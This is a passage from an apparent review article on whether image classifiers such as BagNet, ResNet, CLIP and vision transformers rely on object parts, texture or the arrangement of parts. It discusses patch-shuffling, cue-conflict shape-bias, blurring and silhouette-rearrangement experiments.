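| ResNet-50, as of 2018 | most or all of the image | 76.2% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a more recent transformer | the whole image | 84.1% |

In top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories, BagNet-33 reached 87.6% and ResNet-50 93.0%. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The best bag-of-features classifiers before deep learning reached about 75%.

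The highest-scoring patches show how this is possible. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. It identified book jackets mainly by their lettering, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text on them. BagNet can work almost entirely by counting the patches that score above a threshold for each category. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score for a category with 1 if it passed a suitable threshold and 0 if it didn't, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

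ResNet-50 can respond to larger parts than BagNet-33 can, such as a whole head, without encoding where the head is relative to the legs. Its 15-point lead over BagNet-33 therefore doesn't measure how much the overall arrangement contributes.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNet?

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with several ordinary convolutional networks. Their most direct test used "texturised" photographs, new pictures made by a texture-synthesis algorithm so that a network's features occur together about as often as in the original, but not necessarily in the same places. People find many of these pictures hard to recognise. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, fell only from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the texturised versions (presumably on the top-5 measure, which the paper uses elsewhere).

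This is good evidence that VGG-16 can manage without the overall layout of most photographs. But if one of the network's deeper units responds to, say, an eye above a snout, the algorithm may preserve that arrangement along with the unit's activity. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, so there is no comparable result for them.

Brendel and Bethge next tested whether separate regions contribute independently. Suppose that masking a bicycle's front wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2, and masking its saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, masking both lowers the score by exactly 3 if no patch is large enough to include both. They masked scattered squares covering about a quarter of each picture and compared the total effect with the sum of the separate effects. In VGG-16, regions more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed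 stronger interactions.

However, a network can pass this test and still be very sensitive to arrangement. The fixed-arrangement classifier described earlier, which gives each patch of the cat a point only in its original place, also adds up its evidence patch by patch. Finding that patches contribute independently is therefore evidence that a network doesn't compare distant parts with one another, but not that it lacks a fixed template like this one.

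Two other similarities are weaker evidence. BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks tended to do badly on the same categories, but networks with quite different strategies could also do this if some categories have more lookalikes. The networks also depended on similar regions of the picture. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 scored highest, about 13% of the picture, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading category fell to 0.29. Masking the regions chosen by the best of four standard methods that inspect ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. But a network that relied on the arrangement of eyes and ears would also do badly with the eyes and ears masked.

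Brendel and Bethge concluded, fairly cautiously, that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy". This seems reasonable for VGG-16 but is less well supported for the deeper networks. BagNet's accuracy adds little support, because it shows only that the task can be solved this way, and a network with access to more information may solve it differently. BagNets recognise both objects in at most 5.5% of visual anagrams (pairs of pictures made from the same patches), while some ordinary networks do far better.

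*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained ResNet-50 to tell which image generator had produced a picture. With the patches shuffled in both training and testing, accuracy was 99.4% for 32-pixel patches and 92.5% for 8-pixel ones, so the task evidently requires very little information about how the patches are arranged. But because these networks learned from shuffled pictures, the result doesn't show what a network trained on intact pictures would use. Testing that requires training on intact pictures and changing the arrangement only in the test.

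### Shuffled patches and vision transformers

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested several early transformers on photographs cut into grids of various sizes and shuffled. The DeiT transformers, which had learned from intact ImageNet photographs, kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. *TransMix* (2021) gives an average accuracy of 58.4% across the grid sizes for DeiT-S, a small version. Naseer and colleagues also found that a transformer without position codes did reasonably well on ordinary photographs and tolerated shuffling better than one with codes. They concluded that position codes add little information about the structure of an image.

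The comparison with convolutional networks was not quite fair. When the shuffling grid matches the transformer's own 14-by-14 grid, each patch reaches the transformer intact, and accuracy peaked at this grid size. A convolutional network's filters still slide across the new seams between patches. The transformers' advantage also depended on training, since it disappeared when Naseer and colleagues trained both kinds of network on pictures with altered textures.

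*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shuffling test on newer networks, using 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept.

| Network | 3-by-3 grid | 6-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% |
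| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the difference between them must come from training. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, which may have prepared the networks for the test.

The basic ResNet-50's 28% could reflect damage to local features rather than dependence on arrangement. The pieces in a 6-by-6 grid are only about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside one piece at just 2% or 3% of its positions. Shuffling would therefore change nearly all the features of a BagNet-33 too, although that network ignores how its patches are arranged. The high scores are also ambiguous. People certainly perceive arrangement, yet they kept 76% of their accuracy on the same grid. Tolerance of shuffling may only mean that a few recognisable pieces are enough to choose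 among 16 categories.

Changing position information inside the network avoids the problem of seams. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with position codes in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. In each one they found about 20 internal features that work roughly like coordinates, most of them responding to patches in one band of rows or columns. They then moved these features between patches of the same photograph without changing any pixels. As a control, they replaced each patch's features with those from the same position in another photograph, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Moving the features to the wrong positions lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the control did in the three networks tested. In one case, the network's classification changed from a coffee pot to a water jug.

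By contrast, *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* reports that a transformer trained without position codes was only 1.6 points less accurate on ImageNet than one of the same size trained with them. The two results are compatible, because a network trained without position codes can learn other ways to classify the pictures, while one that has the codes may come to depend on them even though the task barely requires them.

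The experiment by Mannes and colleagues still doesn't show that these transformers have relational concepts. Misplaced position features would also impair a network that matched templates or one that mainly used position to join neighbouring patches into larger parts.

Reordering patches later in a system can have much less effect. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA 1.5, which passes the output of an image network to a language model. Shuffling the image vectors between the two lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.7 points on four sets of questions about pictures. However, the image network had already processed the patches in their correct places, so each vector could carry information about its position. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing spatial information from the vectors themselves significantly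 reduced performance on spatial questions in the models it studied. Qi and colleagues' questions may also need little spatial information. Retraining LLaVA with a single averaged vector in place of 576 lowered accuracy by at most 8.5% on the three sets tested.

### Why might training fail to teach arrangement?

Training reduces a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the parts of a picture already give p = 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and learning the arrangement can reduce it by no more than that. If the parts give only p = 0.6, learning the arrangement can reduce the loss by up to 0.51. So when the parts already predict the label well, training gives the network almost no incentive to learn the arrangement too. Training doesn't discourage it either, so whether the network learns the arrangement depends on which cues it learns most readily.

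*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual test pictures but fail when conditions change. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated an extreme case with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The networks still performed perfectly when the photographs were randomised but did no better than guessing when the digits were, so they had learned the simpler cue, the digits, and ignored the photographs.

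There is some reason to expect that parts are simpler for a network than arrangements, though this may not always be true. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that transformers typically learn simple interactions between inputs before those involving more inputs. An arrangement always involves at least two patches, while a single patch can provide evidence by itself.

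Later work has qualified the claim that networks learn only the simplest cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for the extreme version came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. The bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar joined images and steered networks towards either half by changing the activation function, the non-linear step each unit applies to its input.

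A network may also learn the complex cue but give it little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks often learned the features that define a category even alongside much simpler misleading ones, such as backgrounds. Retraining only the final layer was enough to make the networks rely on the defining features. This does not always work because, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns those features only if they are much less noisy than the misleading ones.

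The amount of data matters too. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the rule and the corrections for its errors. Suppose a parts-only rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of corrections per picture, while a rule that includes arrangement takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The longer rule saves 0.4 bits per picture, so it gives the shorter total description after 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 pictures. If both rules predicted the labels equally well, no amount of data would favour the longer one. Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks switched between cues in the order the theory predicts, although their dataset was also partly artificial.

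ImageNet falls between these cases. BagNet-33 mislabels 39% of the pictures, so using arrangement could improve accuracy, but so could using larger parts. Even if arrangement is the more predictive cue, a network may not rely on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that networks may prefer a less predictive cue if it is more "available", meaning roughly easier to extract from the input.

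The most reliable way to make a network learn arrangement may therefore be to train it on a task it cannot solve from the parts alone, as Brendel and Bethge proposed. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) offers some support from a different pair of cues, coarse and fine patterns in images. Its networks learned from a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the labels better, and they learned the fine ones once the coarse ones were removed from the training set.

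## Does preferring shape to texture mean that a network has learned arrangement?

Preferring shape to texture does not by itself show that a network has learned arrangement. A network with this preference will label a cat with an elephant's skin as a cat, as people do. It might do so because it has learned how a cat's parts are arranged, or because it recognises the outline of one ear. The usual measure of this preference can also change easily when the network does not. Blurring the pictures can raise the same network's score from well below the human level to exactly that level.

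### Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first tested convolutional networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse. But they had learned from photographs, so they might have done worse only because these images looked unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made more natural-looking cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

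Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts a picture until a network's features match those of one image position by position, while the overall statistics of the features match those of a second image regardless of position. The first image supplies the shape and the second the texture. They used 48 pictures of textures and 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. The shape and texture come from the same category in 80 of these and conflict in the other 1,200.

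The textures for animals were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles and other manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" was a picture of many of the objects side by side. A texture in this experiment can therefore contain whole small objects, with their parts in the right places.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The measure of their preference, shape bias, is

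shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue don't count. In the test of AlexNet described earlier, 19.3% of the answers matched the shape and 32.1% the texture, so its shape bias was 19.3 / 51.4, or about 38%. The remaining 48.6% of its answers had no effect on the score. In their own test, Geirhos and colleagues obtained a slightly higher figure for AlexNet:

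| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified every original picture of an object or texture, so an inability to recognise the objects in ordinary photographs does not explain why they classified by texture.

### Training on stylised pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to test whether networks' preference for texture came from their design or their training. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly preserves the object's outline, but its texture no longer helps to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs, so the design evidently permits either preference.

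The stylised pictures were also much harder to classify from small patches. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNet-9 on them, its top-5 accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. BagNet-33's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, while the unrestricted ResNet-50's fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. They concluded that the stylised pictures force a network to combine information over long distances.

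This is good evidence that small patches are no longer enough, but weaker evidence that the network has learned arrangement, because it could succeed by learning larger parts. *The Shape of Events* (2026) provides a more direct test. It shuffled and rotated the patches of test pictures, which breaks up any shape that extends across several patches. The accuracy of a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet fell in much the same way as that of an ordinary network. If stylised training had made the network depend on large-scale shape, its accuracy should have fallen further. The test could probably have detected this, because another network in the paper, trained by a different method, appeared to rely on shape across patches.

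Training ResNet-50 on both stylised and ordinary pictures, then fine-tuning it on ordinary ones, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and improved its ability to locate objects. But these benefits may not come from learning arrangement, or even shape. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that stylisation can make networks more robust to damaged images independently of its effect on shape bias.

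### How scores reached the human level

Larger networks and larger training sets raised shape bias well above ResNet-50's 22%, and image generators then reached the human level. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested the text-to-image generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture with either model, Jaini and colleagues added noise to the picture and had the model reconstruct it using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this for each category and chose the one whose reconstructions were closest to the original. Parti computes the probability of an image directly, so for Parti they chose the category that made the picture most probable.

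| System | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 42% |
| CLIP, averaging 80 phrases per category | 57% |
| CLIP, with one phrase per category | 80% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights | 87% |
| Parti | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| People | 96% |
| Imagen | 99% |

CLIP's shape bias differed by 23 percentage points between its two rows, although the network and the pictures were the same and only the phrases describing the categories changed. Nothing CLIP had learned about the arrangement of objects could have changed between the two tests, which is a reason to be cautious about the other rows. The phrases that produced the lower shape bias also produced higher accuracy across 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, 71% against 55%.

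Wording also matters in vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested many such models, including LLaVA and early versions of Gemini and GPT-4 with vision. The average shape bias was 61.6% when the models chose from a list of categories and 63.9% when they described the picture freely. These averages are much closer to CLIP's than to people's, which isn't surprising, since many of the models use CLIP to process images.

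By changing only the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. In most models, asking for the texture changed the answers more than asking for the shape did. The image network therefore passes on information about both cues, and the language model helps to determine which one the answer follows. In the three models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine more closely, the choice was nearly all or nothing. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, gave almost all its confidence to one answer, and its second choice was usually not the category of the conflicting cue. Instructions also affect people, but when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and report the texture, their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

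Later and better training hasn't removed the preference for texture from image networks in general. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, and that guiding their training with language moved them clearly towards shape.

### Blurring the picture

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models ignore textures because they learn from noisy images, in which fine detail is unreliable. In support of this, adding the same sort of noise while training and testing a ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. The noise also lowered the network's accuracy on the 17 sets of unusual pictures from 56% to 43%.

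Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler explanation. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the test images to 64 by 64 pixels, the size Imagen accepts. Shrinking removes fine detail, and with it much of the texture. Wolff and colleagues tested whether this alone would raise the shape bias of an ordinary network. Without retraining a large CLIP model, they gave it test images that had been either shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again, or blurred.

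They also measured error consistency, which compares the pictures that a network gets wrong with those that people get wrong. If the network and a person agree (both right or both wrong) on a share a of the pictures, and would agree on a share e by chance given their accuracies, then

error consistency = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose both are right on 72% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% and both wrong on 0.28 × 0.28 = 8%, so they would agree on about 60%, which makes e about 0.60. If they actually agree on 75%, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.38.

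| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk pictures | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

CLIP matched people's shape bias with the right amount of blur, and its errors were more like people's than Imagen's were. Blurring also raised the shape bias of almost every other network that Wolff and colleagues tried. A ResNet-101 trained in the standard way reached a shape bias of 0.8, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained with noise.

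Shrinking the pictures accounts for 31 points of the 39-point gap between CLIP and Imagen, so it is probably the main reason for Imagen's score. It less clearly explains the other generators' scores. Jaini and colleagues tested Parti on images 256 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion on images 512 pixels wide, and the two still scored 92% and 93%. Stable Diffusion compares compressed versions of images, which may also lose detail, but Wolff and colleagues did not test this.

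Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring makes networks more human-like because the eye and the early stages of the visual system also filter out fine detail, especially when people see a picture for only a fifth of a second. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to contrast worked about as well as the best blur. If this is right, much of the apparent difference in how people and CLIP recognise objects came from the visual information they received.

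Blurring the images did not change CLIP's weights, so it could not have taught CLIP a relation between parts that it did not already represent. It removed evidence for the texture answer, and CLIP chose the shape answer more often. The result shows that CLIP can use shape when texture is weak. But a blurred picture still has recognisable parts, and a system that looked only for a blurry ear or a blurry wheel could give the same answers.

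### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80% (8 / 10 and 80 / 100), even though the first hardly recognises anything.

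A higher shape bias can make a damaged network look more human. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2 bits. The networks' ImageNet accuracy fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Separate tests with better pictures showed that the networks had become worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

The cue-conflict test also has problems. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both categories in each image, they identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People's 96% shape bias may therefore reflect difficulty identifying the textures as well as a preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives more texture evidence to a network that uses the whole picture. They also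 note that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of the objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Kim and colleagues made a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Half the categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. A shape image shows only the object's contours, in white on black. A texture image shows patches from the object's interior, rearranged to remove larger structure. People identified the shapes 99% of the time and the textures 87%.

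The new measure gives credit for near misses. If the correct category is the network's first choice out of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the image scores 1. If it is the second choice, the image scores 1/2, and if it is the hundredth, 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, S, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity, T. Its preference for texture is then

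texture preference = T / (S + T)

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images but only 0.49, or almost balanced, on the new images. This large drop doesn't show that the original figure was wrong, because the new images come from different categories and present each cue separately. They test how well the network recognises shape or texture alone, whereas cue-conflict images test which cue determines its answer when both are present. A network could recognise both equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict.

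Kim and colleagues defend their benchmark as more accurate mainly by showing that its results match what they expected of various training methods. For example, they expected that training a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images would not affect its preference between shape and texture. REFINED-BIAS showed no significant effect, while the cue-conflict images showed a strong shift towards shape. This is persuasive only to someone who already shares the expectation. The argument about the ratio is much stronger because it follows from the arithmetic, and reporting S and T separately avoids the problem with the ratio.

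Even a perfect measure of sensitivity to contours would not measure sensitivity to arrangement. The contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS are designed to include the overall outline and distinctive local details, and the objects' parts are always in their normal places. A network could therefore recognise a clock from its hands or numerals alone.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. The shuffling test described earlier was one part of this study. People and networks saw the same 800 photographs from 16 categories, with these changes:

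- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine variations but keeps strong edges.
- To suppress what they call global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to shades of grey.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear", which the original experiment did not allow.

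The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a modern convolutional network, and EfficientNet is an older one designed to use little computation.

| Observer | Texture suppressed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
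| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They also found that shuffling did more damage than suppressing texture in most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The exceptions included zebras, stone walls and spiders' webs, which are largely made of repeated patterns. When the network had to choose among all 1,000 categories, suppressing texture did more damage than it had in the earlier test. On average, ResNet-50 then kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% under the 6-by-6 shuffle.

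The balance also depended on the task. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the changes were not equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a filter like theirs left about half of the fine texture in a photograph, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. The network may therefore have done better without texture partly because much of the texture was still there. To correct for this, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared blurred pictures with pictures distorted by a warped grid, matching the two changes by how much category-separating information each was estimated to destroy. At matched levels, convolutional networks were more sensitive to the loss of texture,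 the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion. This probably doesn't settle the matter, because blurring softens contours as well as textures, but it shows that the ranking of the two cues depends on how an experimenter weakens them.

Shuffling also adds sharp lines between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by copying them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and actual shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines cannot explain the whole loss, as Burgert and colleagues point out, but they explain a good deal of it for this network. ConvNeXtV2 was much less sensitive to the lines, scoring 91% with the lines alone and 35% with shuffling.

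### Local shape and parts

A network that relies on local shape can still be a bag of features. Burgert and colleagues use "local shape" to mean the shape of parts, such as the contour of an ear or the curve of a beak. The 6-by-6 shuffle cuts through many such parts, so a network can fail because it no longer detects them, even if it never used their positions.

The coarse shuffle leaves about 44% of BagNet-33's windows intact, while the fine shuffle disrupts nearly all of them. BagNet-33 should therefore perform fairly well under the coarse shuffle and very poorly under the fine one, as the basic ResNet-50 did, even though BagNet-33's concepts include only parts.

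The 83% that ResNet-50 kept under the coarse 3-by-3 shuffle is the more informative figure, because this shuffle destroys the overall layout but leaves many parts whole. The network still usually gave the right answer, which suggests that it rarely needs the layout to choose among these 16 categories. The same is true of people, who kept 97%, so a high score here does not mean that an observer cannot perceive layout.

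People also did far better than the basic ResNet-50 under the fine shuffle, plausibly because they can recognise objects from smaller fragments and are less disturbed by the lines between them. So losing more accuracy under shuffling doesn't necessarily mean that an observer perceives arrangement better.

### What the original finding still supports

The criticisms don't change the original results, in which the standard ImageNet networks of 2018 mostly chose the texture and people mostly chose the shape when shown the same cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues also tested images in which texture filled only an object's silhouette and the background was white, which avoids one of the later objections. People still preferred shape, and the networks still preferred texture, though less strongly. Spreading texture across the background therefore probably exaggerated the original difference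 without creating it.

The finding also shows that the contours of a whole object often did not outweigh a conflicting surface pattern in these networks, although people can recognise an object from its contours alone. The effect of stylised training is good evidence that this depends heavily on the training pictures. The networks still had some information about shape, since the probe of AlexNet described earlier could recover it.

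We can conclude much less about arrangement from the finding, whether a network's score is high or low. A network could score high with a parts-only concept, because style transfer preserves the outlines of individual parts. It could also score low with a fixed-arrangement concept. For example, the cat template described earlier would reject a cat with an elephant's skin, because none of the patches would match.

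To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to rearrange the parts without changing them, as Baker and Elder did with their flipped silhouettes and as visual anagrams do with identical patches. Cue-conflict images instead change the surface of every part and keep the arrangement the same.

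## What happens when the parts are kept and their arrangement is changed?

The result depends on the network. When an experimenter rearranges the parts of a silhouette, people often stop recognising the object, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels tend to classify it as they did before. Some newer transformers behave more like people and can recognise two different animals made from the same 16 pieces. These networks must detect more than which pieces are present, but they might still be detecting larger parts, such as a whole head, wherever they are in the image.

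### Scrambled and saw-toothed outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on silhouettes of familiar objects. Its mistakes suggested that it was matching short stretches of outline. For example, its guesses for a bear drawn mostly with straight lines included "warplane" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but are not shaped like a bear.

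To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes for which the correct label was among VGG-19's five most probable: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts but preserved most of the local edges. In the other, they left the parts in place but gave the whole outline a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten people each saw one type of altered silhouette, mixed with intact silhouettes of other objects. They saw each picture for one second and then wrote down what it showed.

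| Version | People correct | Correct label among VGG-19's first five |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Outline saw-toothed | 92% | 0 of 6 |

VGG-19 missed only one of the rearranged silhouettes, the shirt, which it labeled "sweatshirt". For the saw-toothed silhouettes, the correct label ranked 96th on average, and the network's guesses included poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

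Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have no access to an object's overall shape, which goes further than their results. They tested only six objects, chosen because VGG-19 recognised them, and they allowed the network five guesses but people only one. Rearrangement also had some effect on VGG-19, which on average gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact. People could also give answers that were unavailable to the network. One person described the rearranged violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and everyone pointed out that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their categories. VGG-19 has to divide its probability among 1,000 categories, none of which is "pieces of a violin". The experiment is good evidence that VGG-19 depended more on local edges than people did, but weak evidence that it ignored everything else.

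### Frankenstein animals

Baker and Elder's flipped silhouettes are a better test because they leave large parts of the animal intact. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), they compared ordinary animal silhouettes with two altered kinds. They made "fragmented" silhouettes by cutting each animal across the middle and moving the halves apart. They made "Frankenstein" silhouettes, such as the wolf described earlier, by flipping one half from left to right and rejoining it to the other. They also turned all three kinds upside down.

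*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023) reports that both people and networks did worse on the fragmented silhouettes. This is weak evidence about arrangement, because cutting an animal in half also gives each piece a new straight edge. The Frankenstein silhouettes avoid that problem. People did worse on them than on the ordinary silhouettes, while the networks did equally well on both. Turning the pictures upside down made them harder for both people and networks, but people's performance fell less on the Frankenstein silhouettes than on the ordinary ones. The networks showed no such difference.

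The result held for several kinds of network, including a ResNet trained on stylised pictures, vision transformers, and CORnet, a network modelled on the brain that feeds some of its output back into earlier processing. A template of a whole wolf would match a Frankenstein wolf poorly, so these networks were apparently not using whole-animal templates for silhouettes either. They could have recognised the top or bottom half of a wolf, whichever way each half faced.

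Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape has no effect, and that black silhouettes can hide small changes in arrangement. Jarvers and Neumann object more generally that the networks had learned from photographs, and that networks often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. A network might use both local edges and overall shape in photographs, but only local edges in silhouettes. The results, though correct for silhouettes, would then be misleading about photographs.

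Jarvers and Neumann also compared networks' internal responses to photographs and to silhouettes with damaged local or overall shape. Convolutional networks that pass information straight from each layer to the next could not combine shape across the whole object. Networks with recurrent connections, which feed information back, or residual connections, which let it skip layers, were weakly sensitive to overall shape in their middle layers but lost this sensitivity in later layers. AlexNet showed a similar loss in the probe experiment described earlier. A network's middle layers can therefore be more sensitive to arrangement than its final answers indicate.

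Later work suggests that transformers treat an outline partly as a texture. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, described each animal's outline as a sum of waves. A wave's amplitude gives the size of its bends, and its phase gives their position along the outline. Randomising only the phases therefore preserves how much an outline bends at each scale but not where. They compared these phase-randomised outlines with others whose amplitudes were also uninformative. Two transformers did better with the original amplitudes, so they could use information from an outline whose bends were in the wrong places. The 68 people in the study depended critically on phase.

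### Finding the intact picture

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, used photographs instead of silhouettes. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs with the kind of texture-synthesis algorithm described earlier, which keeps local features but not their places. Thirty-two people saw each trio of the original and its two scrambled versions for 0.8 seconds and picked the odd one out. A network's choice was the picture whose final-layer feature vector differed most from the other two. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

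| Observer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches (masked autoencoder) | 93.7% |
| People | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels (DINO) | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 52.6% |

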